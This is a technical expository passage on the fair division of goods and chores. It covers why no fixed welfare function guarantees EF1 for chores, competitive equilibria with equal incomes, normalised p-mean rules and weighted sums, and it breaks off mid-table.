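This agrees with what the agents want, because both prefer utilities of 4 to utilities of 3. The products of the three lists are 16, 12 and 9. To guarantee fairness, the rule must favour the larger product at each step, whether the items are goods or chores. This leads toward higher utilities for goods but higher costs for chores.

The argument extends to any number of agents. With *n* agents and 2*n* identical chores, EF1 again requires two each. Moving one chore from one agent to another multiplies the receiver's cost by 3/2 and the giver's by 1/2. If we use two instances in a row, as above, so that each of the two agents is the receiver once, both costs end up at 3/4 of their original level. For three agents, we can apply this first to Alice and Bob and then to Alice and Carol:

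*C(4, 4, 4) ≤ C(3, 3, 4) ≤ C(2.25, 3, 3)*.

Everyone's cost has fallen, but the score has not. With more agents, we repeat the procedure until it has reached everyone.

### Why fairness pulls toward a larger product

The multiply-and-divide lemma explains why the product appears in this example. Under the lemma, if equal splits of identical items always score best, then multiplying one agent's entry in the list by any positive number and dividing another's by the same number leaves the score unchanged. Celine and colleagues used it for goods, but we can derive a version for chores from it. Suppose that *C* is continuous when all costs are positive, and that the rule guarantees PROP*k*, the version of proportionality in which each agent may disregard *k* of her chores.

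1. **Fair allocations are close to an equal split.** As for goods, take any positive list *x = (x₁, …, xₙ)* and create *nL* identical items, here chores that cost agent *i* *xᵢ/L* each. PROP*k* lets her do at most *L + k* of them. Since somebody has to do every chore, she must also do at least *L − (n − 1)k*, so the costs approach *x* as *L* grows.

2. **The equal split must have the lowest score.** Unequal divisions again come as close as we like to any positive list *y* whose ratios *yᵢ/xᵢ* add up to *n*. Since the rule now minimises, the inequality for goods is reversed: *C(x) ≤ C(y)*.

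3. **The score depends only on the product.** Reversing the signs in step 2 gives *−C(x) ≥ −C(y)*, which is the inequality in the lemma. Celine and colleagues state the lemma for functions that never fall, whereas −*C* falls when all costs rise. But their proof of the lemma uses only the inequality and continuity, so it applies to −*C* as well. As for goods, lists with the same product must therefore have the same score.

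4. **A lower product must have a lower score.** Compare (1, 1) with (1.5, 0.5). The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, so step 2 requires *C(1, 1) ≤ C(1.5, 0.5)*. The product of the second list is 0.75. By step 3, it has the same score as the equal list with that product, which is about (0.87, 0.87). But both costs are lower there than in (1, 1), so the score must be lower too. Hence *C(1, 1) > C(1.5, 0.5)*, which contradicts step 2.

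The choice of numbers in step 4 does not matter. If *n* positive ratios add up to *n*, their average is 1, so their product is at most 1, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average. The product equals 1 only if every ratio is 1. The equal split of identical items therefore has the largest product of any division, and a rule that maximises the product of utilities favours it. A rule for chores has to give lower costs a better score, so if the score depends only on the product, the equal split scores worst.

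This derivation assumes that the welfare function is continuous and that fairness keeps the allocation close to an equal split. The two-instance argument makes neither assumption, so it also applies to discontinuous functions and very loose approximations.

Even if *C* need not rise with costs, no continuous function of the costs guarantees EF1 when the rule may break ties arbitrarily. If *C* falls when costs rise, the first three steps still hold, and they imply that a larger product can never have a worse score. The rule then in effect maximises the product of costs, possibly with ties. This works well with identical chores but fails in the modified three-chore example from the previous section. The two allocations with the largest product violate EF1, and so do the two in which one agent does everything. At least one of these four always has the lowest score, so the rule may choose it.

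### Scale and sign

An older result in welfare economics also depends on whether utilities can be negative. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, studied continuous rankings of utility lists that stay the same when we multiply any agent's utilities by a positive constant. The rankings must also place one list above another if everyone has more utility in it. When all utilities are positive, such a ranking must order lists by the product of the agents' utilities, each raised to an exponent that may differ between agents. Nash welfare is the case in which all the exponents are equal. When utilities can take any sign, the only such rankings are dictatorships, in which one agent's utility determines the whole ranking.

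Comparing a mixed list with (0, 0) suggests why. Rescaling leaves zeros unchanged, so if (1, −1) ranks at least as high as (0, 0), then so does (0.001, −1,000), and any gain to the first agent, however small, makes up for any loss to the second. If (1, −1) ranks lower, any loss to the second agent, however small, outweighs any gain to the first. In either case, the sizes of the gain and the loss do not affect how the list ranks against (0, 0). This problem does not occur with goods alone, because nobody can have less than zero.

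A dictatorial rule does not guarantee EF1, because a rule that depends only on Alice's costs gives all the chores to others. The definition of EF1 does not mention rescaling, so Weymark and Tsui's theorem does not by itself prove the impossibility for chores. It does explain why we cannot extend the ranking that works for goods to negative utilities and keep it independent of scale.

### Which rules the impossibility covers

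The two-instance argument only compares lists and never uses the size of a score, so it also applies to rankings that no single number can represent, such as leximin. It also covers rules that work in stages, as long as they rank the same lists the same way in every instance and rank a list higher when everyone's costs are lower.

The theorem does not apply to rules that use information outside the list. In the four-chore example, the list (3, 1) does not show that Alice's chores make up three quarters of her cost for all four, while Bob's make up one thirteenth of his. An objective that divides each agent's cost by her cost for all the chores uses these fractions.

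The impossibility theorem also does not apply to a rule that discards inefficient allocations and then picks the remaining one with the largest product of costs. In the four-chore example, the efficient lists are (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 5), (1, 9) and (0, 13), so the rule picks (2, 5), which is EF1. It also picks the fair allocation if the agents swap costs. The list (2, 8) has a larger product than (2, 5), but the rule discards it because (2, 5) is available and better for Bob. If (2, 5) were not available, (2, 8) might be efficient, and the rule could then pick it. A fixed cost function cannot treat a list differently depending on which others are available. The rule still fails EF1 in the eight-chore example from the previous section.

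Fair and efficient allocations can also exist despite the theorem. The four-chore example has one, with costs of (2, 5). Any allocation that costs Alice 2 or less leaves Bob with at least two chores, which cost him at least 5, so neither can gain without the other losing. Barman, Prakash HV and colleagues (2025), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, note that two agents with additive values can always find an EF1 and Pareto-efficient allocation, even of mixed items. For chores, Mahara (2025), in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, proved that such an allocation exists for any number of agents and can be fractionally Pareto efficient, which is a stronger form of efficiency. Mackenzie and Suzuki showed that fractional Pareto efficiency is not always compatible with EF1 when agents have additive values over a mix of goods and chores.

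## What does the product still tell us when items can be split?

Two people can share a plot of land in any proportion or divide the hours of a cleaning shift. Even a painting can be treated as divisible if its owners take turns or draw lots. Economists have a rule for dividing such items that is envy-free and Pareto efficient for goods, chores and mixtures of the two. It imitates a market in which everyone has the same income. For goods, this rule gives the same result as maximising the product of utilities. For chores, the product can still be used to identify the market outcomes, but those outcomes need not maximise or minimise it.

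### A market with equal incomes

Economists call the rule *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, and Bogomolnaia and colleagues trace it to a 1974 article by Varian. Each agent gets one unit of artificial money, and every good has a price. Each agent then buys the bundle she likes best that she can afford. The prices are in equilibrium if these purchases exactly use up all the goods.

Nobody envies anybody in equilibrium, because each agent could have bought anyone else's bundle. The outcome is also Pareto efficient. In a Pareto improvement, the agents who gained would have bundles costing more than their budget of 1, or they would have bought them already. Every other agent's new bundle would cost at least 1, or she could have bought it and used the leftover money to do better. The new bundles would therefore cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain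 the same goods.

With additive values, agents buy only the goods that give them the most value per unit of money. Consider two goods:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 1 |
| Bob | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that a costs 4/3 and b costs 2/3. Alice gets a value of 3 per unit of money from a and 1.5 from b, so she spends everything on a and gets three quarters of it. Bob gets 1.5 per unit of money from either good, so he is willing to buy the last quarter of a and all of b, which costs him 1. Their utilities are 3 and 1.5. Alice values Bob's bundle at 2, and Bob values hers at 1.5, the same as his own.

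Maximising the product gives the same division. If Alice gets a fraction *x* of item *a* and Bob gets everything else, the product is *4x(3 − 2x)*. This is largest at *x* = 3/4, where it equals 4.5. If Alice had all of item *a*, the product would be at most 4.

### Why the market maximises the product

*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) credits this equivalence to Eisenberg and Gale (1959). For additive values, we can derive it from small transfers.

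Suppose a division maximises the product, and let *Uᵢ* be agent *i*'s utility. If *i* passes a tiny fraction of good *a* to *j*, her utility falls in proportion to *uᵢ(a)/Uᵢ*, and *j*'s rises in proportion to *uⱼ(a)/Uⱼ*. The product would increase if *j*'s ratio were larger. Whenever *i* has some of *a*, we therefore have

*uᵢ(a)/Uᵢ ≥ uⱼ(a)/Uⱼ* for every *j*.

These are the *first-order conditions*. They resemble the transfer test for indivisible goods, except that in that test the receiver's denominator includes the good she would get. Here the piece transferred is tiny, so its addition to the denominator is negligible.

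Let the price of each good be the largest of its ratios, *pₐ = max uᵢ(a)/Uᵢ*. An agent who has some of a good has the largest ratio for it, so her whole bundle costs *Uᵢ/Uᵢ* = 1. No good gives her more than *Uᵢ* utility per unit of money, so she cannot find a better bundle for the same amount. The division is therefore an equilibrium, and the equal incomes follow from the maximisation.

Conversely, in an equilibrium agent *i* gets at most *Uᵢ* per unit of money, so any bundle that gives her utility *Uᵢ′* costs at least *Uᵢ′/Uᵢ*. All the goods together cost *n*, so in any other division the ratios *Uᵢ′/Uᵢ* add up to at most *n*. As in the earlier argument about identical items, the product of these ratios is therefore at most 1, so no other division has a larger product of utilities.

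The equilibrium utilities are also unique. If two divisions with different utilities both had the largest product, an even mixture of them would have a larger product still.

In *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) discuss an objection to the rule. Suppose that three agents each want a different one of three goods, and a fourth values all three equally. In equilibrium, each of the first three gets three quarters of the good she wants, and the fourth gets a quarter of every good. The fourth agent's flexibility lets the others get more of what they want, but she gets no more than she would from an equal split of every good. A rival rule would give her half of each good. Bogomolnaia and Moulin consider that too generous, because it exceeds an equal share of every good.

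### Adding chores to the market

Chores have wages instead of prices. Everyone must earn the same amount, and each agent chooses the bundle that earns it with the least disutility. Again, no agent envies another, because she could have earned enough by choosing the other's bundle. If there are goods as well, agents can spend their wages on them.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved in 2017 that an equilibrium exists for every mixed manna, with a common budget of 1, 0 or −1. A budget of −1 means that each agent must earn 1 more than she spends. Their main example has two chores and a third item, c, whose value varies:

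| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −3 | *v* |
| Bob | −2 | −1 | *v* |

For the following values of *v*, Alice does a, Bob does b, and they share c equally:

| *v* | Utilities | Budget | Wage for a and for b | Price of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −½, −½ | −1 | 2 | 2 |

When *v* = 4, Alice spends her budget of 1 and her wage of 1 on half of c. When *v* = 1, she earns 2 and spends 1 on half of c, which leaves the required 1.

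The three rows correspond to the three cases of their theorem:

- If all the agents who like at least one item can have positive utility at once, the equilibria are the divisions that maximise the product of these agents' utilities. Anyone who likes nothing gets zero. The equilibrium utilities are unique.
- If a utility of zero for everyone is feasible and Pareto efficient, everyone gets zero.
- Otherwise, everyone has negative utility. The equilibria are the critical points of the product of disutilities on the *efficient frontier*, which consists of the utility lists that Pareto-efficient divisions produce.

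An equilibrium therefore never benefits one agent while harming another. With additive values, we can easily tell which case applies by using a linear program to find the highest utility level that all the agents who like at least one item can reach at once. The corresponding question for indivisible items is NP-hard.

### Critical points

A *critical point* is a point where the first-order conditions hold, so that small changes have no initial tendency to improve the objective. The top of a hill qualifies, but so can the bottom of a valley. For chores, let *dᵢ(a)* be agent *i*'s disutility for all of chore *a* and *Dᵢ* her total disutility. Whenever *i* does some of *a*, the condition is

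*dᵢ(a)/Dᵢ ≤ dⱼ(a)/Dⱼ* for every *j*.

If agent *i* passed a little of a chore to agent *j*, *j*'s disutility would rise by at least as large a percentage as *i*'s fell. Each chore's wage is the smallest ratio, across agents, of an agent's disutility for the whole chore to the total disutility of their share. At these wages, every agent earns exactly 1.

We can find all the equilibria in the example if we leave out c. In an efficient division, Alice does no part of b unless she does all of a, because she minds a less than Bob does and b more. There are two possibilities:

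- Alice does a fraction *x* of a, and Bob does the rest. The product of disutilities is *x(3 − 2x)*.
- Alice does all of a and a fraction *y* of b. The product is *(1 + 3y)(1 − y)*.

The first expression peaks at *x* = 3/4 and the second at *y* = 1/3. Between the peaks is a low point, where each agent does one whole chore. All three are equilibria:

| Alice does | Bob does | Disutilities | Product | Wages for a and b |
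|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¾ of a | ¼ of a, all of b | 0.75, 1.5 | 1.125 | 4/3, 2/3 |
| all of a | all of b | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| all of a, ⅓ of b | ⅔ of b | 2, 0.67 | 1.33 | 1/2, 3/2 |

In the last row, for example, both chores give Alice a disutility of 2 per unit of pay. She earns 1/2 from chore a and 1/2 from her third of chore b. Bob earns 1 from the rest of b, and chore a would give him much more disutility per unit of pay. The product is smallest, at zero, when one agent does everything, but those divisions are not equilibria.

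The uniqueness argument for goods fails for chores at one step. *Dᵢ* is now the least disutility per unit of pay that agent *i* can achieve, so in any other division the ratios *Dᵢ′/Dᵢ* add up to at least *n*, whereas for goods the corresponding ratios add up to at most *n*. This places no limit on their product. For example, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 0.67) makes the ratios add up to 2.67 and raises the product, while moving to (0, 3) makes them add up to 3 and lowers the product to zero.

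### Choosing among many equilibria

There can be up to 2*m* − 1 equilibria with different utilities when two agents divide *m* chores, and up to 2*n* − 1 when *n* agents divide two chores. In general, the number can grow exponentially with the smaller of *n* and *m*.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues show this growth with an example of six agents and five chores. Each of the first five agents has a disutility of 1 for a different chore and 3 for each of the others. The sixth has a disutility of 1 for every chore. For every non-empty group of the first five, there is an equilibrium in which the sixth agent helps exactly that group, which gives 31 equilibria. If she helps only one agent, the two of them each do half of that agent's chore, and the other four each do a whole chore. The first five agents are in equivalent positions, but one has half the disutility of the others.

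Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the efficient division with the largest product of disutilities. This division is always an equilibrium, and the utilities it gives are almost always unique. They offer no specific ethical argument for this choice, and the two-chore example gives a reason to doubt it. The rule picks the last row of the table, where Alice has a disutility of 2. She would be no worse off if she and Bob each did half of each chore. The middle row would halve her disutility and raise Bob's only from 0.67 to 1.

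They also give an axiomatic argument for the competitive rule. Suppose a rule does not depend on the scale of anyone's values and treats divisions with the same utilities alike. Suppose it is also efficient, gives identical agents the same utility and never benefits one agent while harming another. Finally, suppose that any division it chooses remains available when someone lowers her value for an item she does not receive. The rule must then allow every equilibrium. For chores, such a rule therefore often cannot settle on a single list of utilities.

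### Sudden jumps

A rule is *continuous* if small changes in the agents' values cause only small changes in their utilities. With at least four agents and at least two chores, no rule that always selects a single list of utilities, whether or not it uses a market, can be efficient, envy-free and continuous.

The following disutilities illustrate the proof:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 10 |
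| Bob | 2 | 10 |
| Carol | 50 | 10 |
| Dan | 100 | 10 |

The efficient and envy-free divisions form three separate groups. In one, Alice does all of a and between 10% and 17.5% of b, while the others share the rest of b equally. Another includes the division in which Alice and Bob each do half of a, and Carol and Dan each do half of b. In the third, Dan does all of b and between 10% and 17.5% of a, while the others share the rest of a equally.

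If Carol's disutility for a gradually falls to 5 and Dan's to 20, the first group stays the same and the other two disappear. For instance, Carol would now envy Bob if she did half of b and he did half of a. A rule whose initial allocation was in either of the other groups must therefore jump to the first at some point. If its initial allocation was in the first group, a mirror-image change to Alice's and Bob's values would force a jump.

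This problem does not arise with two agents, because an efficient division is then envy-free exactly when neither agent is worse off than under an equal split of every item. The divisions that meet this condition form a single connected set.

### When less work makes someone worse off

If part of a chore disappears or more of a good becomes available, we might expect nobody to end up worse off. This property is called *resource monotonicity*. Without it, some agents have a reason to hide new goods or create extra chores.

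With additive values, the competitive rule for goods is resource monotonic. But with two or more agents and two or more chores, no efficient rule that selects a single list of utilities can be resource monotonic and also guarantee every agent at least the utility of an equal split.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove this with two agents. Alice's disutilities are 1 for chore a and 4 for chore b, and Bob's are 4 and 1. Disutilities of (1, 1) are feasible, so in any efficient division, at least one agent has a disutility of 1 or less. Suppose Alice does, and eight ninths of chore a disappears.

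Half of the remaining work would give Bob a disutility of (4/9 + 1)/2 = 13/18, so he cannot do more than 13/18 of b. Alice must do at least the other 5/18, which gives her a disutility of at least 10/9. She is now worse off, although there is less work to do. If Bob instead starts with a disutility of 1 or less, the same argument works when b shrinks.

Treating time off from a chore as a good does not avoid such problems. Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out that each chore creates *n* − 1 exemptions and nobody can use more than one of them, a limit that goods don't have. With two agents, there is only one exemption per chore, so the limit has no effect. Resource monotonicity must then fail for another reason, which is that removing part of a chore also removes the exemption from it.

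Because of these difficulties, Bogomolnaia and colleagues preferred a different rule for chores in their 2016 paper. It selects an efficient division in which each agent bears the same fraction of the disutility she would bear from doing all the chores. In the two-chore example, that fraction is 4/13, or about 31%. The rule is continuous and determines each agent's utility uniquely, but it can create envy when there are more than two agents.

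The underlying idea, that everyone should be indifferent between their own bundle and some common bundle, does not extend to mixed items. Suppose Alice values a at 1 and b at −2, while Bob values a at −2 and b at 1. The only efficient division gives each of them the item they like, for a total utility of 2. But any common bundle would give them a total utility of zero or less, so they cannot both be indifferent between it and their own bundles.

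### Computing an equilibrium

For goods, fast exact methods exist even for many agents and goods. For chores, exact methods run in polynomial time if the number of agents or the number of chores is fixed. According to *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025), Garg and McGlaughlin extended this result to mixed items.

In November 2026, two teams independently proved that finding an exact equilibrium is *CLS-complete* in the general case (Kroer, Mehta and Nan, *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores*; Liu, Ma and colleagues, *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete*). Every problem in the class CLS has a solution that a form of continuous local search can find, though the search may take a huge number of steps. A polynomial-time method for chores would give one for every problem in CLS, which several standard assumptions in cryptography imply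 is impossible.

Neither proof settles the case of equal incomes, because both constructions require some agents to earn more than others. Kroer and colleagues need only two income levels, 1 and 2*ᵏ*. We could replace an agent who must earn 2*ᵏ* with 2*ᵏ* identical agents who must earn 1 each, but this would make the problem exponentially larger.

They also give a fast exact method for the special case in which each chore has a length and a difficulty, and agents differ only in how much weight they give the two. The table of disutilities then has rank at most two, and the number of arithmetic steps grows roughly as *nm(n + m)*.

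Approximate equilibria are much easier to find. Equilibria satisfy the first-order conditions for *minimising* the product of disutilities, but a method that simply reduces the product tends to drive it to zero, where someone does no work. Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive Equilibrium for Chores*, avoid this by working with a related problem that has no such zero points. Their method solves a linear program at each step. It solved every instance they tried, with hundreds of agents and up to 1,000 chores, usually in 10 to 30 steps.

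### Is the competitive rule welfarist?

Bogomolnaia and colleagues call the competitive rule welfarist, even for chores, meaning only that the set of feasible utility lists determines which lists the rule selects. Maximising one fixed function meets this requirement, apart from ties, but so do rules that depend on the shape of the set. The label is therefore consistent with Eckart and colleagues' theorem that no fixed cost function guarantees envy-freeness, even for divisible chores.

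For example, the division with disutilities (1, 1) is an equilibrium in the two-chore table. Suppose instead there is a single chore, with a disutility of 3 for Alice and 1.5 for Bob. If Alice does a third of it and Bob does the rest, the disutilities are again (1, 1), and the division is efficient. But it is not an equilibrium, because equal earnings require each agent to do half, which gives disutilities of (1.5, 0.75).

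The trade-offs at (1, 1) differ between the two problems. With the single chore, lowering Alice's disutility by 1% raises Bob's by only 0.5%, so the first-order conditions fail. With two chores, the same reduction raises Bob's by 2%, and lowering Bob's by 1% raises Alice's by 3%. These trade-offs can be read from the set of feasible lists but not from the list (1, 1) alone.

The rule that picks the efficient division with the largest product of disutilities is also welfarist only in the weaker sense. For divisible chores, it is envy-free because it always selects an equilibrium. For indivisible chores, the efficient lists are isolated points, so there are no small transfers from which to derive wages. The rule can then violate EF1, as in the eight-chore example.

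## Does it help to let the objective depend on the instance?

The impossibility theorem covers only rules that apply one fixed function to the agents' utilities or costs. A rule can use more information about the instance while still optimising a formula in two simple ways. It can divide each agent's utility by her value for all the items, or it can maximise a weighted sum of utilities with weights chosen separately for each instance.

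### Normalised p-means

The *p-mean* of *n* non-negative numbers is

*((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)*.

This is the ordinary average when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, the minimum as *p* falls without limit, and the maximum as *p* rises without limit. The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian standards therefore belong to this family. If *p* is zero or negative and one of the numbers is zero, the mean is zero.

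Eckart and colleagues take the p-mean of fractions instead of raw utilities. For goods, each agent's fraction is her value for her own bundle divided by her value for all the goods, and the rule maximises the p-mean of these fractions. For chores, each agent's fraction is her cost for her own bundle divided by her cost for all the chores, and the rule minimises the p-mean. Both objectives are called *normalised p-means*.

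Normalising makes the agents' units irrelevant. In the earlier example of ten identical goods, each good is now worth a tenth of the total to each agent, so every normalised p-mean with *p* below 1 is largest when they get five each. Normalising changes nothing at *p* = 0, because units already don't affect which allocation maximises the product.

Because it also uses the agents' totals, a normalised p-mean is not a welfare function. This is how it avoids the contradiction in the four-chore example, where all the chores together cost Alice 4 and Bob 13. With *p* = 2, minimising the mean is the same as minimising the sum of the squared fractions:

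| Costs (Alice, Bob) | Sum in the original instance | Sum after the agents exchange costs |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.568 | 0.116 |
| (1, 3) | 0.116 | 0.568 |

The ranking of the two lists reverses when the agents swap costs, which is impossible with a fixed function. The rule picks an EF1 allocation in both instances, with costs of (2, 5) and (5, 2) respectively.

For indivisible items, Eckart and colleagues proved the following:

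| | Two agents | Three or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | EF1 and Pareto efficient for every *p* ≤ 0; PROP1 can fail for every *p* > 0 | PROP1 can fail for every *p* except 0 |
| Chores | EF1 and Pareto efficient for every *p* ≥ 2; PROP1 can fail for every *p* < 2 | PROP1 can fail for every *p* below *n* |

### Why two agents are a special case

With two agents, the fractions of total value that each agent assigns to the two bundles add up to 1. If Alice values her own bundle at 40% of the total, she values Bob's at 60%. Each agent's fraction for their own bundle therefore shows whether they envy the other, which their raw utility for it does not. With a third agent, Alice's fraction for her own bundle no longer shows how she values each of the other bundles.

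The proof for two agents and goods builds on the proof for the product. For *p* ≤ 0, the p-mean of two positive numbers rises whenever their product rises and the smaller number does not fall. Suppose both agents have positive utility but the allocation violates EF1 for Alice. Then her fraction *x* is below one half.

- If Bob's fraction is at most one half, exchanging the bundles helps Alice and does not hurt Bob.
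- If Bob's fraction is more than one half, the earlier proof gives a good whose transfer to Alice raises the product. If Bob still has at least *x* afterwards, the smaller fraction has not fallen, so the p-mean rises.
- If the transfer would leave Bob with less than *x*, the agents also exchange bundles after it. Alice then has Bob's old bundle without the good, which she values at more than *x* because EF1 failed. Bob has everything else, which he values at more than 1 − *x*. Both the product and the smaller fraction have risen.

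This does not contradict Yuen and Suksompong's theorem that only the product works for goods, since that theorem is about welfarist rules. The argument also extends beyond p-means. Celine and colleagues showed that, for two agents with equal totals, a rule that adds up a function of each utility guarantees EF1 if its score rises whenever the product rises and the smaller utility does not fall. They also showed that the function must be concave, meaning that each extra unit of utility adds no more to the score than the one before.

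Concavity alone is not enough. Square roots are concave and correspond to *p* = 1/2, but they fail in an instance with 21 goods of type A and 21 of type B:

| | Each A | Each B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 4 | 210 |
| Bob | 8 | 2 | 210 |

The sum of the square roots is largest when Alice gets all the B goods and one A good, a bundle worth 90 to her, and Bob gets the other 20 A goods, worth 160 to him. One more good would raise Alice's utility to at most 96, still below her equal share of 105, so the allocation is not even PROP1.

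### Goods with three or more agents

Eckart and colleagues use an instance with three agents and seven goods to show that PROP1 can fail for every negative *p*. Here is a version with whole numbers, in which everyone's total is 700:

| | Each of six small goods | Large good |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 100 | 100 |
| Bob | 7 | 658 |
| Carol | 0 | 700 |

If *p* is negative, Carol must get the large good, because otherwise her utility is zero and so is the p-mean. Alice and Bob share the small goods. For *p* = −1, the mean is largest when the sum of the reciprocals of the three fractions is smallest:

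| Alice's goods | Bob's goods | Alice's fraction | Bob's fraction | Sum of reciprocals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1/7 | 5% | 28.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2/7 | 4% | 29.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/7 | 3% | 36.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4/7 | 2% | 52.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5/7 | 1% | 102.4 |

The rule gives Alice one good. Adding another would raise her fraction to only 2/7, which is below her equal share of 1/3, so the allocation is not PROP1.

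Normalising puts the agents' totals on a common scale, but not the values of the goods that Alice and Bob divide. Most of Bob's total comes from the large good, which he cannot have. His fraction is therefore tiny whatever he gets, and the rule gives him almost all the small goods to raise it. This does not affect the product, which is largest when Alice and Bob get three small goods each.

The same values cause the failure for every *p* below −1. The failure also occurs for every *p* between −1 and 0 if Bob's small goods are worth little enough, and they have to be worth less as *p* gets closer to zero. At *p* = −0.1, each must be worth less than about half a millionth of his total for the rule to leave Alice with only one good.

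The results are better for divisible goods. Eckart and colleagues proved that maximising the normalised p-mean for any *p* ≤ 0 gives every agent at least an equal share by her own values, and that the division is Pareto efficient. But it need not be envy-free. Suppose that Alice wants only good b, Bob values a and b equally, and Carol gets 80% of her total from a and 20% from b. As *p* falls without limit, the rule approaches the division that maximises the smallest fraction:

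| | Share of a | Share of b | Fraction of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 8/17 | 8/17 |
| Bob | 7/17 | 9/17 | 8/17 |
| Carol | 10/17 | 0 | 8/17 |

Everyone has more than a third, but Alice envies Bob because he has more of b. The division is a market equilibrium with unequal incomes. Both goods have the same price, and Bob's bundle costs twice as much as Alice's.

This market also leads to a fair allocation of indivisible goods. Eckart and colleagues first find the best division as if the goods could be split, then apply a rounding method by Barman and Krishnamurthy. The method keeps the prices fixed and gives each good to one agent for whom it is among the best buys. Any agent whose goods are priced below her original budget in total would make up the difference with one more good. The result is therefore PROP1 and Pareto efficient, even though applying the objective directly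 to indivisible goods can violate PROP1.

### Chores with three or more agents

For chores, a larger *p* makes the objective more sensitive to the agent with the highest fraction. Suppose that three agents divide 100 small chores and one large one:

| | Each small chore | Large chore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 7 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Bob | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Carol | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

Bob or Carol does the large chore at no cost. With *p* = 2, the rule gives Alice 50 small chores, which cost her 350, and the others 25 each. An equal share of all the work would cost Alice about 333. Removing one chore would still leave her cost at 343, above that share, so the allocation is not PROP1. With *p* = 3, she does 46 small chores at a cost of 322, which is below her equal share.

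Divisible chores show why the number of agents matters. Suppose that a division minimises the normalised p-mean for some *p* > 1, and let *cᵢ* be agent *i*'s fraction. Passing a little of a chore from *k* to *j* cannot lower the sum of the *p*th powers. For every chore *a* that *k* does some of, this gives

*cₖ^(p−1) · dₖ(a) ≤ cⱼ^(p−1) · dⱼ(a)*,

where *d* is an agent's cost for the whole chore as a fraction of her total.

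1. **Add over *k*'s chores.** The left side becomes *cₖᵖ*, and the right side becomes *cⱼ^(p−1)* times *j*'s cost for *k*'s share.

2. **Add over all agents *k*.** Agent *j*'s costs for all the shares add up to 1, so

   *c₁ᵖ + … + cₙᵖ ≤ cⱼ^(p−1)*.

3. **Compare the extremes.** Let *m* be the smallest fraction and *M* the largest. Choosing *j* as the agent with fraction *m* gives *Mᵖ + (n − 1)mᵖ ≤ m^(p−1)*, or

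   *Mᵖ ≤ m^(p−1) · (1 − (n − 1)m)*.

   It also follows that *m* is at most 1/*n*.

4. **Find the largest possible *M*.** The right side rises with *m* until *m = (p − 1)/(p(n − 1))*. If *p* ≥ *n*, this point is at or above 1/*n*, so the right side is no larger than its value at *m* = 1/*n*, which is *(1/n)ᵖ*. Hence no agent does more than an equal share. If *p* < *n*, the right side peaks earlier, which leaves room for *M* to exceed 1/*n*.

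Eckart and colleagues give a more general but looser bound: no agent's cost exceeds *n^(1/p)* times an equal share. If *p* is the natural logarithm of *n*, this factor is about 2.72 for any number of agents. Rounding to whole chores then leaves each agent with at most one chore more than their share would allow. With the calculation above, this rounding gives a PROP1 and Pareto-efficient allocation when *p* ≥ *n*.

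### Does every chore instance have some *p* that works?

Eckart and colleagues left open whether every instance with indivisible chores has some range of *p* at or above *n* that works when the rule minimises the objective directly. The two examples below, which are not from the works cited here, show that the answer is no for EF1 with three agents and for PROP1 with five.

Consider EF1 with these costs:

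| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Carol | 4 | 4 | 2 |

EF1 requires each agent to do one chore, since otherwise somebody does at least two while somebody else does none. The best such allocation gives c to Alice or Carol, and a and b to the other two agents, so the fractions are 40%, 20% and 10%. If Bob instead does both a and b, and Alice or Carol does c, the fractions are 20%, 20% and 0. Compared in order from highest to lowest, two of these fractions are lower than in the EF1 allocation and one is equal. The allocation that violates EF1 therefore has a lower p-mean for every *p*, including *p* ≤ 0, where its mean is zero.

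PROP1 is easier to satisfy, but it can also fail for every *p*:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 21 | 21 | 58 |
| Each of four others | 45 | 45 | 10 |

Everyone's total is 100, so an equal share is 20. If one agent does both a and b, her cost is at least 21 even without one of her chores, which violates PROP1. Every PROP1 allocation therefore gives a and b to different agents. One of them is not Alice and has a cost of at least 45, and the other has a cost of at least 21. But if Alice does both and someone else does c, Alice's cost is 42, the other agent's is 10, and everyone else's is zero. This allocation has a lower p-mean than every PROP1 allocation for all *p* > 0. For *p* ≤ 0, every allocation has a p-mean of zero because somebody is idle, so the rule may pick one that violates PROP1.

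Any objective that treats the agents alike and rises whenever one of their fractions rises gives the unfair allocation a higher value, so the failure is not specific to p-means. The example also works with more agents if each added agent has the same costs as the four others, because an equal share is then even smaller. It does not show whether some *p* always gives PROP1 with three or four agents.

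Normalising is harder with mixed manna because an agent's values for goods and chores can add up to zero. Eckart and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Weights and fractional Pareto efficiency

Another approach is to give each agent *i* a positive weight *λᵢ* and maximise

*λ₁u₁(A₁) + … + λₙuₙ(Aₙ)*.

The impossibility theorem applies if the weights stay the same in every instance, but not if they can change with the agents' values.

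The allocations that such sums can select are exactly the fractionally Pareto-efficient (fPO) ones. An allocation is fPO if no lottery over allocations gives some agent a higher expected utility and nobody a lower one. For additive values, splitting items can produce the same utilities as lotteries, because half of an item is worth as much as a 50% chance of getting it.

The following example separates fPO from ordinary Pareto efficiency:

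| | a | b |
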